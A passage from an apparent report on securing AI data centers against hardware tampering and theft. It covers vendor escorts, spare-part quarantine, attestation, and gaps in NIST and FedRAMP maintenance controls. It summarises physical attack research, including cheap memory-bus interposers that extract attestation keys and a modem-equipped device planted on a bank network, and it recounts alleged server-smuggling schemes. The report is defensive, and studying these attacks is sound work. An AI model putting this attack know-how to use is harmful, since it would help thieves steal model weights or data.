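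Reviewers watch recordings after the technician has left, and few sites will have time to review every visit. If reviewers check a random 10% of visits, they have at best a 10% chance of seeing a single act of tampering. If someone steals parts on five separate visits, there is a 41% chance that reviewers pick at least one of those recordings. Spot checks are therefore better suited to catching repeated theft than a single implant.

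The retention period also limits what video can show. The thefts from US Navy ships went on for about nine months, so a 90-day archive would have covered only about the last third. A site could keep footage of vendor visits for several years without keeping footage of empty aisles for as long.

### Vetting resident vendor staff

An operator with a large cluster can ask the vendor to station the same few technicians at the site. Under the eCFR, outside workers like these must pass the same vetting as employees if they need frequent or extended unescorted access to a US nuclear plant. They then receive a badge that identifies them as non-employees who need no escort.

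Regular technicians are easier to identify at the door, and they learn to use the site's own tools and laptops. Vetting a person once takes less work than escorting them several times a day. But regular technicians report to the vendor, which may reassign them at short notice. They also learn where the cameras are and which escorts pay attention. A resident post would be more valuable to an intelligence service than a single visit.

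Each resident technician should therefore still work alongside one of the operator's employees. Under the SL5 draft, residents could work without an escort only if they held SenL-5, a status designed for people who guard the model weights. Few operators are likely to give that status to a vendor's employee, so residents at a site that follows the draft would probably need an escort for every repair.

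The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes letting companies that build reactors escort certain construction workers instead of enrolling them in a program that includes drug and alcohol testing. The change is meant to reduce the burden on the industry. Escorting costs less than vetting for people who come once or for a short period, but the cost grows with every visit, so it is a poor substitute for vetting when the same technicians return each week.

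### Training the operator's own staff

Someone who knows enough to supervise a GPU board replacement under MA-5 already knows most of what's needed to do one. An operator that trains skilled escorts has therefore given them much of the training they would need to do warranty repairs themselves, though it still needs the vendor's certification and permission under the warranty.

Using the operator's own staff would also cut the job from three people to two under the strict reading of the SL5 rule, because one SenL-5 employee would do the repair while another watched. Lambda already limits access to its own employees and data center providers with a specific need, and authorized employees carry out maintenance and upgrades.

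Employees have disadvantages too. They visit the same racks day after day, so a corrupt employee has far more opportunities than a vendor technician who comes twice a year. The person watching is also a colleague, who may hesitate to question a friend. Rotating the pairs would help with both problems, and so would using the same equipment list and final check for employees and vendors.

For most large operators, trained employees are probably the best choice for common repairs, with vendor visits reserved for faults that need the maker's specialists. These visits would be less frequent, but each would carry more risk because the specialist would know far more than the escort and often bring unfamiliar equipment. The site should assign its most experienced hardware engineer to escort the specialist, even if that takes the engineer away from other repairs for a day.

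## How are spare parts checked on entry and failed parts on exit?

An escort can watch a technician fit a new tray but can't see whether someone altered it before it arrived. So the site has to check each new tray before it reaches the rack, and each failed tray before it leaves the building. A 100,000-GPU cluster has about 11 GPU replacements a day, so staff would do each check about 4,000 times a year.

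### From the loading dock to the rack

The checks start with the order. The maker sends the site the tray's serial number, a list of its main components and the numbers of the seals on the box. The maker should send this information electronically, because anyone who opens the box in transit can also replace the packing slip.

The driver delivers to a loading dock with no direct route into the server hall. A receiving clerk compares the box and its seals with the maker's message, photographs them and signs for the delivery. If a seal is broken or has the wrong number, the box goes to security unopened. An intact seal is only modest evidence that nobody has tampered with the box, because a skilled attacker can open or copy many types of seal.

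The tray then goes into quarantine, a locked room for parts that the site has not yet approved. An inspector who was not involved in ordering the tray opens the box, checks the serial numbers on the tray and its boards, and compares the inside with photographs of a tray known to be good. The inspector then starts the tray on a test bench with no connection to the cluster, reads its firmware versions and checks its cryptographic identity. For a liquid-cooled tray, the bench needs its own coolant supply.

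For SL5 sites, Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They also want sites to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests should show that the chips keep the host processor out of their memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware.

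Approved trays go to the spares store. If replacements take two weeks to arrive, the site needs to stock at least 154 trays, which would contain 616 GPUs. Stored equipment is easy to steal because nobody is using it. A server that disappears from a rack triggers an alarm within seconds, but a missing spare may go unnoticed until the next stock count. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CBP IT employee pleads guilty to stealing*, a US Customs and Border Protection employee took 27 laptops worth over $67,000 from the building where the agency stored them. He sold one on eBay three months later.

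When a repair ticket calls for a tray, the storekeeper picks one at random and scans its serial number. Random selection makes it harder for an attacker to get an altered tray into a particular rack. The technician scans the tray again at the rack and installs it. Before the server rejoins the cluster, management software reads the serial numbers of its components and compares them with the record from quarantine. If they match, the software updates the record for that slot. An unused tray goes back to quarantine because it has been out of the storekeeper's control.

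### From the rack to the vendor

The technician scans the failed tray as it leaves the rack and takes it to a locked cage for outgoing parts. Staff there identify every component in the tray that could still hold data.

| Component | What it may still hold | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | Model weights, checkpoints, logs | Remove and destroy |
| BMC storage | Passwords, network settings, event logs | Erase, or keep the module if it won't start |
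| Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip | Encryption and identity keys | Clear, and cancel the keys elsewhere |
| Firmware chips on the main board, GPUs and network cards | Settings, error records, possibly hidden data | Rewrite with the maker's version |
| GPU memory and main memory | Nothing after a few minutes without power | Leave unplugged |

Drives are the main concern because they are the only parts here likely to hold a whole model. It would take more than 15,000 firmware chips of 64 megabytes each to carry one terabyte, but a single chip could easily hold a stolen password or encryption key. Some BMCs have several gigabytes of storage and need almost as much care as a drive.

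Failed hardware is often hard to wipe. Staff can't confirm that a drive has been erased if it doesn't respond, and they can't use a dead BMC to clear its own memory. They can sometimes rewrite a firmware chip directly with a chip programmer. If that doesn't work, they have to remove the chip, which may void the warranty, or keep the whole board.

A second person then confirms that the drive bays are empty, compares the remaining components with the tray's record, and seals the box. At the exit, a guard checks the seal number and the signed approval for removal. The outbound record stays open until the vendor confirms by serial number that it has received the tray. Without this confirmation, a driver could keep the tray and the site's records would still look complete.

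### What each log entry must hold

| Information | Inbound entry | Outbound entry |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Repair ticket, rack and slot | Repair ticket, rack and slot |
| Identity | Serial numbers of the tray and its main components, and a code identifying each cryptographic certificate | The same, as far as staff can still read them |
| Shipment | Order number, carrier, seal numbers | Return number, carrier, seal numbers |
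| Checks | Inspector, result, photographs, firmware versions | Each data-bearing part, what happened to it, who did it and who witnessed it |
| Custody | Name, time and place at every handover | Name, time and place at every handover |
| Outcome | Installed, returned to quarantine or rejected | Vendor's receipt, certificate of destruction or storage location |

The ticket number connects the two entries. Each tray replacement ticket should show one tray going into a slot and one coming out of the same slot. The tray coming out must be the one the site's records already listed in that slot.

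The failed tray should also match its own inbound entry, which may be two years old. If it arrived with four GPUs and leaves with three, or with four that have different serial numbers, a later ticket should explain the change. This comparison detects the removal or swap of a single component, which a count of whole trays would miss.

The store needs a separate check:

**spares at the start + deliveries approved + unused trays put back − trays issued = spares at the end**

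Suppose the store starts the week with 60 trays, approves 77, puts none back and issues 75. It should end the week with 62. If the storekeeper finds 61, he or she has to check only that week's movements. At a site that counts once a year, the storekeeper would have to check about 4,000 movements.

### The NIST controls

The table summarizes the five controls in NIST's catalog that apply most directly to parts.

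| Control | Requirement | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| MA-2, controlled maintenance | Keep and review repair records, approve removal for off-site repair, wipe equipment before it leaves, and check affected security controls afterwards | Repair ticket and removal approval |
| PE-16, delivery and removal | Authorize and control components entering and leaving, and keep records of them | Loading dock |
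| PE-3(2), an enhancement to physical access control | Check at the boundary for data or components on their way out | Exit |
| SR-10, inspection | Inspect chosen components for tampering at random, at set intervals or when there are signs of a problem | Quarantine |
| SR-11, component authenticity | Maintain a policy and the means to detect counterfeits and keep them out, and report any that turn up | Purchasing and quarantine |

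These controls let the organization choose which components PE-16 covers, how often guards do exit checks, and what information staff must wipe under MA-2. A site could meet PE-16 with a delivery log and a removal log that nobody compares, because none of the five controls requires matching them.

SR-10 is more specific about when to inspect. NIST lists changes in packaging, specifications, factory location or supplier as reasons. SR-10 also covers components that have been outside the organization's control. This is relevant to warranty replacements, which may be refurbished parts from another customer's data center. The site should ask the vendor whether a part is refurbished and, if so, give it the full inspection.

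An enhancement to SR-11 requires the organization to control the configuration of parts waiting for repair and repaired parts waiting to go back into service. A cage of failed trays therefore needs the same records as the spares store.

### Warranty returns and data that must stay

The vendor usually wants the failed part back to find out why it broke and to reuse whatever still works, and contracts commonly charge the customer for parts that aren't returned. But a security policy may forbid returning them. For example, Boston University's data center standard bars staff from returning failed storage media to a vendor without permission from the information security office, even if the data is encrypted. The owner of the data center service must also approve any removal of equipment.

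Banning the return of encrypted drives can be reasonable, even though the data is unreadable without the key. The person packing a dead drive often can't confirm that encryption was on, or that no copy of the key exists elsewhere. An intelligence service could also keep the drive and wait for someone to steal the key.

The conflict is fairly easy to resolve for drives, because server makers such as Dell and HPE sell services that let customers keep failed drives without losing the warranty replacement. A drive costs far less than the tray around it, so an AI developer should buy this option for every server.

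Trays are harder because few operators would accept losing all 4,000 failed trays a year, along with the working GPUs in them. The loss would be much smaller if staff removed all the drives, wiped the remaining components and kept only the trays they couldn't wipe. Assuming they couldn't wipe 5% of failed trays, the site would keep 200 a year, or 0.8% of the cluster.

The operator should settle these cases in the purchase contract. The vendor could agree to accept a serial number, photographs and a certificate of destruction in place of the part. It could also get the fault logs after the site has reviewed them, or examine the tray on site. But the maker may need to cut open a failed component to find a defect that affects thousands of others, so an operator that never returns failed parts may go on buying ones with the same fault.

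A site that expects attacks by the most capable states should not let any part that could hold weights or keys leave in working condition. Most other sites can reasonably return a tray after removing its drives and rewriting its firmware.

### Correct labels on the wrong hardware

All these records depend on knowing which part is in the box, and labels are weak evidence of that. For example, in March 2026 US prosecutors charged two Supermicro employees and a contractor in a smuggling case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for the manufacturer's compliance team to inspect. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China.

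Some of the same dummies were allegedly on display again when the US Commerce Department came to inspect. Prosecutors say that the contractor and a broker prepared them by using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded the work.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes claims in the indictment that the group arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The group also allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data center space for its purchases.

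The contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). One was conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, the third defendant has not appeared in court, and the company is not a defendant.

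A thief could take a real server tray from the spares store and leave an empty shell with the right sticker. The shell would soon be noticed in a rack because it wouldn't start, but it could sit on a storeroom shelf for months while the stock count stayed correct. The storekeeper should therefore choose a few trays at random during each count and have someone start them on the test bench.

False labels can also hide what is leaving. In another smuggling case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes allegations that workers in US warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". Similarly, a working GPU could leave a data center in a box marked as a broken power supply. To detect this, guards need to open or X-ray some boxes as well as read the labels.

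A swap inside a genuine computer is even less visible. *US border agent charged with stealing computer parts at Maine office* (Weidmayer, 2026) reports that a Customs and Border Protection supervisor was federally charged with stealing hardware from 46 computers. According to an affidavit described by Tom's Hardware, 39 of the computers no longer had their original processors, six had different memory modules and eight had changes to their hard drives. In some, much cheaper Pentiums had replaced recent Intel chips.

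The supervisor allegedly traded in processors at an online retailer 16 times between May 2025 and July 2026, for about $200 each. The port director ordered the supervisor in writing not to move any computers or parts, and hidden cameras later recorded computers being opened during the midnight shift. The supervisor reportedly admitted the swaps in an interview, but the reports describe charges, not a conviction. World Journal's *中國男奮鬥成美國CBP高管 卻因圖小利被捕* notes that the affidavit does not suggest the substitute parts were for spying.

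The supervisor allegedly took computers to a training room and swapped the parts inside them, so an inventory that only counted whole computers would have found nothing missing. But an operating system can read a computer's processor model in a fraction of a second, so software that compared each machine with its purchase record every night would probably have revealed the first swap by the next morning. A data center can run the same comparison on every server without sending anyone into the hall.

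Inventory software is less useful once a part has left the server. Suppose four failed drives are waiting in the outgoing cage for destruction. The software already lists them as removed, so it raises no alarm if someone carries them out in a bag.

The site should therefore search people and bags at the exit, even if its records are good. It should also destroy drives quickly, since a thief has more chances to take a drive that waits weeks for disposal.

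### Checking identity cryptographically

Anyone can copy a serial number, but a chip can also contain a secret key that is extremely hard to copy. NIST's practice guide SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), demonstrates how buyers can use such keys to check laptops and servers. The method relies on a platform certificate, a list of a computer's components that the maker signs digitally. For a new server, it works like this:

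1. At the factory, the maker lists the server's components and their serial numbers, links the list to the key in the server's TPM, and signs it.
2. The buyer stores the certificate with the purchase record.
3. When the server arrives, staff start it in quarantine. Software verifies the maker's signature on the certificate.
4. The software sends the TPM a random challenge that only a chip with the right private key can answer. A recorded answer from another server won't work, because the challenge is different each time.
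5. The software reads the components now in the server and compares them with the certificate. Any difference stops the delivery.

Comparing the result with the purchase record is essential because a genuine tray swapped in from the same maker also has a certificate with a valid signature. The swap shows up only because the site never ordered a tray with that identity.

This check would have exposed the alleged dummy servers immediately, since an empty shell has no chip to answer the challenge. It would also have shown different processors in the customs computers, if those computers had come with platform certificates.

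The certificate is less reliable for some components than for others. The TPM proves its identity with a key, but many other parts only report a serial number as text, which a counterfeit could copy. Stronger protection requires a separate key in each important component. NVIDIA's recent data center GPUs have one, and the company issues certificates for them. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips in their most protected areas to have identity keys from the factory, for example in fuses that the maker sets permanently. The chips must also authenticate one another before exchanging data, without relying on the host processor.

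Each replacement makes the list of components out of date, so a cluster with 11 GPU replacements a day would produce at least 11 mismatches a day if nobody updated the list. Makers can issue an additional certificate that records the change. The site can also keep its own signed list and let software update it only when the new component's identity matches a part on an open repair ticket. Staff would then see only the mismatches that don't correspond to a repair.

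The same identities can make stolen hardware less valuable. NVIDIA says it provides no service or support for systems smuggled to China (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware*, 2026). If a site reports a stolen GPU's identity to the maker, the maker could similarly refuse warranty service to whoever buys it. This would deter some resellers, but not a state that wants the data on a stolen drive.

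A valid identity shows that the chip is genuine, but it doesn't rule out attacks on genuine hardware, such as adding an extra chip to the same board.

### Parts without a cryptographic identity

Many parts that technicians replace have no secret key, including cables, fans and most cooling equipment.

| Part | Identity it provides | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Recent data center GPUs | Key in the chip with a certificate from the maker | Challenge the chip and compare its identity with the purchase record |
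| Servers with a TPM and platform certificate | Key in the TPM | Challenge the TPM and compare the component list |
| Some newer drives and network cards | Key in the controller chip | Challenge the chip, if the model supports it |
| Memory modules, power supplies, optical transceivers and many copper network cables | Usually a serial number stored as text | Compare the text and inspect a sample |
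| Fans, power cords, plain fiber, hoses and fittings | Usually none | Compare appearance and weight, and X-ray or cut open a sample |

The stored text helps catch mistakes, such as a transceiver of the wrong model. It provides little protection against an attacker, who can buy inexpensive equipment to rewrite the serial number in many transceivers.

Cables and fans are cheap enough that staff can check a delivery by taking a random sample apart. Suppose a delivery contains 1,000 cables and staff cut open 50 at random. If ten are doctored, staff have about a 40% chance of opening at least one. If only one is doctored, the chance falls to 5%. Sampling therefore works better against a large batch of counterfeits than against a single implant meant for one rack.

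To make such targeting harder, the site can buy common parts from a distributor's ordinary stock without naming the data center that will use them. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend using several suppliers where possible, so that an attacker who compromises one can't alter every cable. The storekeeper then picks each cable at random, as with the trays. An attacker would have to alter many cables to have a good chance of reaching a particular server, which makes it more likely that an inspector opens an altered one.

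Sites can be stricter with these parts on exit. A used fan or cable has little warranty value, so the site can shred it on the premises instead of returning it to a vendor.

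## Can servers protect themselves if an unauthorized device gets in?

Some unauthorized devices will get past the checks at the door, and how much damage they do depends on the server's own defenses. Current hardware protects the data on stolen drives well and detects many swapped chips. It is much weaker against a device planted inside the server, because chipmakers assume that the data center keeps attackers away from the hardware.

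### Six hardware defenses

The most established defense is encrypted storage. A thief who takes an encrypted drive without its key can't read anything on it. But if the key is in a chip on the same tray, someone who steals the whole tray gets both. The site should keep the keys on a separate server, which releases them only after the tray passes attestation. Encrypted storage does little against a device planted in a running server, because the server has already unlocked its drives.

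Memory encryption scrambles data as it travels between the processor and the memory modules. Confidential computing builds on this by running a program in an area that even the server's administrator can't read. Intel's versions are SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that runs on a physical one). AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines.

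NVIDIA extends this protection to its GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a GPU in confidential mode turns off its hardware debugging port and gives the BMC only basic health data. A technician's laptop on the BMC port could then do much less harm. But this mode requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, and the trays in a GB300 rack have NVIDIA's own Grace processors instead. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 as extending the protection to a whole rack.

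If the links between chips are encrypted, a doctored cable or connector would record only scrambled data. In confidential computing mode, NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt their traffic with the server's processor. They also add a code to each message to reveal any change, and they reject a recorded message that someone sends again. The links between GPUs are unencrypted on the Hopper generation, but Blackwell encrypts them for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine.

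Attestation is the main defense against swapped chips. An NVIDIA GPU proves its identity and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so both a counterfeit and a chip with altered firmware should fail the check. Attestation doesn't detect a device that only listens, because such a device changes nothing that the chips measure.

Tamper sensors range from a switch under the lid to a fine wire mesh around a chip. They can raise an alarm or erase the keys when someone opens the enclosure. Thiergart and colleagues want this protection to cover the part of an AI chip that stores keys as well as its computing cores and memory, where data has to be unencrypted during calculation. Frequent repairs make sensors harder to use because an authorized technician sets off the same switch as an intruder.

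The table gives a rough judgment of how well each defense works against the three threats.

| Defense | Planted device | Swapped part | Stolen part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Little help while the server is running | Little help | Strong, if the key is elsewhere |
| Memory encryption | Stops simple eavesdropping, but fails against some devices on the memory bus | Little help | Makes any leftover memory contents unreadable |
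| Protected execution | Limits devices that work through software or the BMC | Little help without attestation | Erases its keys when the GPU resets |
| Attestation | Misses devices that only listen | Strong for chips with their own keys | Can stop a stolen server from obtaining new keys |
| Encrypted links | Strong on the links it covers | Limits altered cables and switches | Not relevant |
| Tamper sensors | Detect the opening of a covered enclosure | Detect the opening of a covered enclosure | Can erase keys |

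### Three attacks on protected memory

In three studies published in 2025, researchers defeated protected execution using a device on the memory bus, the set of connections between a processor and its memory modules.

The first, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. According to KU Leuven, the device cost less than 50 euros and an attacker needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard. SecurityWeek reported that the same team had published BadRAM, an attack using $10 worth of equipment, the year before. Intel and AMD issued software fixes for BadRAM, but Battering RAM gets around them.

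Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University carried out the second study, WireTap. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* puts its cost at about $1,000. Both studies used DDR4, an older generation of server memory.

The third study, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory generation in current servers. It reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of attack.

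| Study | Protection tested | Approximate cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | $1,000 | Secrecy of protected memory, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of protected memory; attestation on Intel systems |

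The loss of an attestation key is the most serious result. Chuang and colleagues took one from an Intel server that had passed every check as fully up to date. With it, they could produce valid-looking attestations for a system with no protection. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then run GPU programs without protection while the customer's checks still passed.

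These costs are within the budget RAND assumes for amateurs at SL1, although the work takes more skill than RAND expects of them. Cost is therefore a poor barrier, and a site has to rely on keeping people away from the memory bus.

The attackers in the TEE.fail study also controlled the server's operating system. A technician who planted only a memory device would probably need administrator access too, or an accomplice who has it. This is another reason to limit each repair password to one tray. But an attacker could also steal a server and extract its attestation key on a workbench, away from any escort who might notice.

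### Why the chipmakers didn't treat these as flaws

Intel responded to the first two studies by saying that such attacks are outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It cited its own 2021 paper and said it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps the same position for DDR5.

AMD took the same view. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the researchers compromised the secrecy of encrypted data, but rules out mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives KU Leuven and its collaborators a similar answer.

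NVIDIA's position is less clear. Two months before TEE.fail became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed "basic physical attacks" among the threats that confidential mode covers and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those it doesn't. Their goals for the basic category include stopping leaks through devices placed on memory buses. But they leave encrypting the server's main memory to the processor maker, and Intel and AMD both exclude attacks of this kind. A buyer could easily assume that NVIDIA's goal covers main memory, although none of the three companies has promised to stop these attacks there.

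The chipmakers' argument is reasonable, since they design these processors for buildings with guards and locked doors. They also gave up some encryption strength to protect more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, which would be impractical for a large AI model. The server version can protect a terabyte.

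Customers often buy protected execution so they don't have to trust the operator. Guo and Tomlinson, for example, describe confidential computing as isolating data from the data center's own operators. This fairly describes its purpose against software attacks, but it is too optimistic when staff or vendors can open the server.

### Fixes and newer attacks

Intel says that an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode doesn't protect against a device that only reads data, and Chuang and colleagues carried out their attack on fifth-generation Xeons. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so current servers will probably keep this weakness until their owners replace them.

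A chipmaker may still fix an attack that falls outside its official threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw that requires physical access, and the company released updates for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution. A site should therefore install such updates even when the chipmaker doesn't classify the problem as a vulnerability.

In 2026, researchers also broke AMD's protection without touching the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes an attack called Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. It succeeded every time in the researchers' tests. Tool checks can't stop an attack like this, but it is another reason not to relax them based on attestation alone.

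### Making a stolen attestation key useless

Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept attestations only from particular processors they know are in a secure place. Intel similarly recommends that owners use their machines' certificates to show which ones they control. This is easier for a data center than for most users of protected execution, because the operator already records every server it buys.

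The list of accepted processors has to change with every repair. If a tray goes back to its vendor with a working processor, the processor's attestation key leaves with it. Software should therefore remove each tray's identity from the list as soon as the technician scans it out of the rack. Any key that someone later extracts from that tray would then be useless at the site.

The list doesn't help if someone extracts a key from a tray and returns the tray to the hall. The site should treat an unexplained absence of a few hours like a broken seal, and send the tray back through inspection even if it passes attestation.

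### A small computer on a bank's network

An intruder can also plug a device into the network between the servers without opening them. In *UNC2891 Bank Heist* (2025), the security company Group-IB describes a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card, that someone had connected to the same network switch as a bank's cash machine. It had a 4G modem, so the attackers could reach it over the mobile network without passing through the bank's firewall.

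Investigators noticed that the bank's network monitoring server was sending out a signal every ten minutes and repeatedly trying to contact an unfamiliar device, which turned out to be the Raspberry Pi. Removing it was not enough, because the attackers had also gained access to a mail server. According to Group-IB, the bank stopped the operation before the attackers could make fraudulent cash withdrawals.

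Simple checks could have revealed the device earlier. Network switches record which ports are in use and the hardware address of each connected device. Software could have compared that record with an inventory every night and reported the extra entry. A switch that admits only devices with a valid certificate should have refused the connection.

In the 100,000-GPU cluster, the inventory would need an entry for each of 25,000 BMC connections, plus those for switches, cooling and power equipment. Software can compare the inventory with the switch's records in minutes, while checking 1,389 racks by eye would take about 46 hours at two minutes per rack. An occasional visual check is still worthwhile because some devices only listen and never appear in those records, and others can copy the address of an approved machine.

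The modem is the most worrying part of this case for an AI developer. Thiergart and colleagues want a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, but a device with its own mobile connection bypasses that limit. At 50 megabits per second, it could send a terabyte in less than two days. Their draft also calls for shielded racks around these systems and bans wireless devices from the area. The shielding would block the modem's signal, but only while the rack doors are closed.

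### Apple's sealed servers

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes an unusually thorough process for checking the hardware behind the service of the same name, which handles AI requests too large for an iPhone or Mac. At the factory, Apple lists each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch.

When the server reaches the data center, Apple checks it again before allowing it into service. Several teams compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate tied to a key in the server's security chip. A customer's device will not send data to a server without a valid certificate.

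Apple's servers also create a new key for the data drive at every restart and don't keep the old one, so a drive from a stolen server should hold no readable customer data. This works well for requests that last seconds, but a training cluster has to keep checkpoints for weeks, so it can't discard its storage keys at every restart.

A repair undermines several of these steps. The certificate is the hardest to manage, because the security chip and its key stay the same when a technician adds or replaces another component. The table lists what an operator copying Apple's process would have to do after opening a server.

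| Step in Apple's process | Value after a repair | What the operator needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Component list and images | Still useful for comparison | Add images of the new parts |
| Seal and tamper switch | None, because someone has opened the server | Inspect, reseal and reset |
| Check on arrival | Out of date | Repeat it |
| Outside observer | None for the repair, unless present | Have the observer attend or review the recheck |
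| Certificate | May still be valid for a changed server | Suspend it until the recheck is complete |

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service and can add entries but not change old ones. Components that someone could exploit to extract customer data must also pass checks based on security chips or keys from at least two independent vendors.

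The second check is a sensible response to the memory-bus studies, because a stolen Intel key would not be enough to impersonate an approved server. The ledger would also make it harder to add an unknown machine unnoticed. But neither measure can detect a listening device inside a server already on the ledger, so Apple still depends on controls over who opens Google's servers and what those people bring with them.

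### Rechecking a server after a repair

For an AI data center, the safest approach is to treat an opened server as untrusted until it has passed a new inspection. A practical sequence would be:

1. When the repair ticket opens, software suspends the server's certificate and blocks its access to storage keys and model weights.
2. Before the technician closes the tray, someone else photographs the inside and compares it with the reference images. For the most sensitive systems, staff also X-ray the tray.
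3. Staff start the server on an isolated network, install approved firmware and confirm that its debugging modes are off. NVIDIA's GPUs, for instance, have a developer mode that keeps encryption on but opens performance counters, which can reveal information about the program that is running.
4. The server attests its processor, GPUs and other chips that have keys. Software compares the results with the earlier record and the parts on the ticket.
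5. Staff reseal the tray and reset any tamper sensor. The software then restores the server's certificate and access.

Some legitimate repairs will fail the fourth step. NVIDIA describes a feature on certain Hopper GPUs that permanently turns off a faulty section of memory, so that the owner doesn't have to return the GPU. The repair changes the measurements that the GPU reports, and older versions of NVIDIA's driver reject them. NVIDIA advises customers to update the driver and says these failures are not a security problem.

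But if staff attribute every failed attestation after a repair to a "known memory issue", an altered GPU could get through. The server should stay out of service until someone has matched the failure to a specific change on the repair ticket and the GPU has passed attestation with the updated driver.

Rechecking servers after technicians open them is manageable. If technicians open a server in half of the cluster's 25 daily jobs, and each recheck takes 30 minutes of staff time, the total is a little over six hours a day. Replacing a whole tray reduces the work because the new tray has already passed inspection in quarantine and nobody has to open it in the hall. Staff still need to check the cables and connectors around it.

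The second step deserves the most care because it is the only one likely to find a device that monitors the memory bus. Such a device can leave every serial number, firmware version and attestation result unchanged. An inspector with a clear image of the memory slots has a reasonable chance of noticing it, but only if the site took a reference image before the first repair.

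## What do current standards require of AI data centers, and what do they leave out?

Few of the checks described so far are compulsory, and an operator's obligations currently depend mostly on its customers. Newman writes in *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development* that industry standards, rather than legislation, usually define how data centers operate day to day. The American Security Project wants the US government to designate AI data centers as a critical infrastructure sector and set baselines for their physical security.

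### Contracts, audits and classified rooms

Business customers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant assesses a company's controls, or a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Both leave so much freedom that an operator can have both and still let vendors plug in their own laptops. A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that the company itself has described. ISO 27001 includes maintaining equipment properly and wiping it before disposal, but doesn't require anyone to count tools.

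FedRAMP is more specific, but it applies only to cloud services that US agencies use. A developer's private training cluster doesn't have to comply unless a contract requires it. The table shows which of NIST's maintenance controls each FedRAMP class includes. Classes B, C and D appear to correspond to the program's older Low, Moderate and High baselines.

| Control | Class B | Class C | Class D |
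|---|---|---|---|
| MA-1, policy and procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MA-2, controlled maintenance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MA-2(2), automated repair records | No | No | Yes |
| MA-3, maintenance tools, with enhancements 1 to 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| MA-4, maintenance over a network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MA-4(3), comparable security for remote maintenance | No | No | Yes |
| MA-5, maintenance personnel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
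| MA-5(1), people without appropriate access | No | Escort only | Yes |
| MA-6, timely maintenance | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Total, out of 28 controls and enhancements** | **4** | **10** | **12** |

A Class B provider therefore has no specific duty to control maintenance tools. Sixteen of the 28 items appear in no class. Three of these concern clearances and citizenship for classified systems, but others would be useful in any server hall. One requires staff to log remote maintenance sessions and review them for unusual behavior. Another, MA-7, lets an organization restrict repairs to trusted facilities.

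FedRAMP also leaves most of the details to the provider. It adds guidance to only two of the 28 items, both about maintenance personnel. The provider decides, for example, what a repair record contains and who approves the removal of equipment. A record with only a date and a server number could satisfy MA-2 if those were the only contents the provider had specified.

MA-6 could work against the other controls. It requires the provider to obtain spare parts or support within a time it chooses. If a provider has chosen four hours and a site runs out of approved trays, staff will be tempted to skip quarantine for the next delivery.

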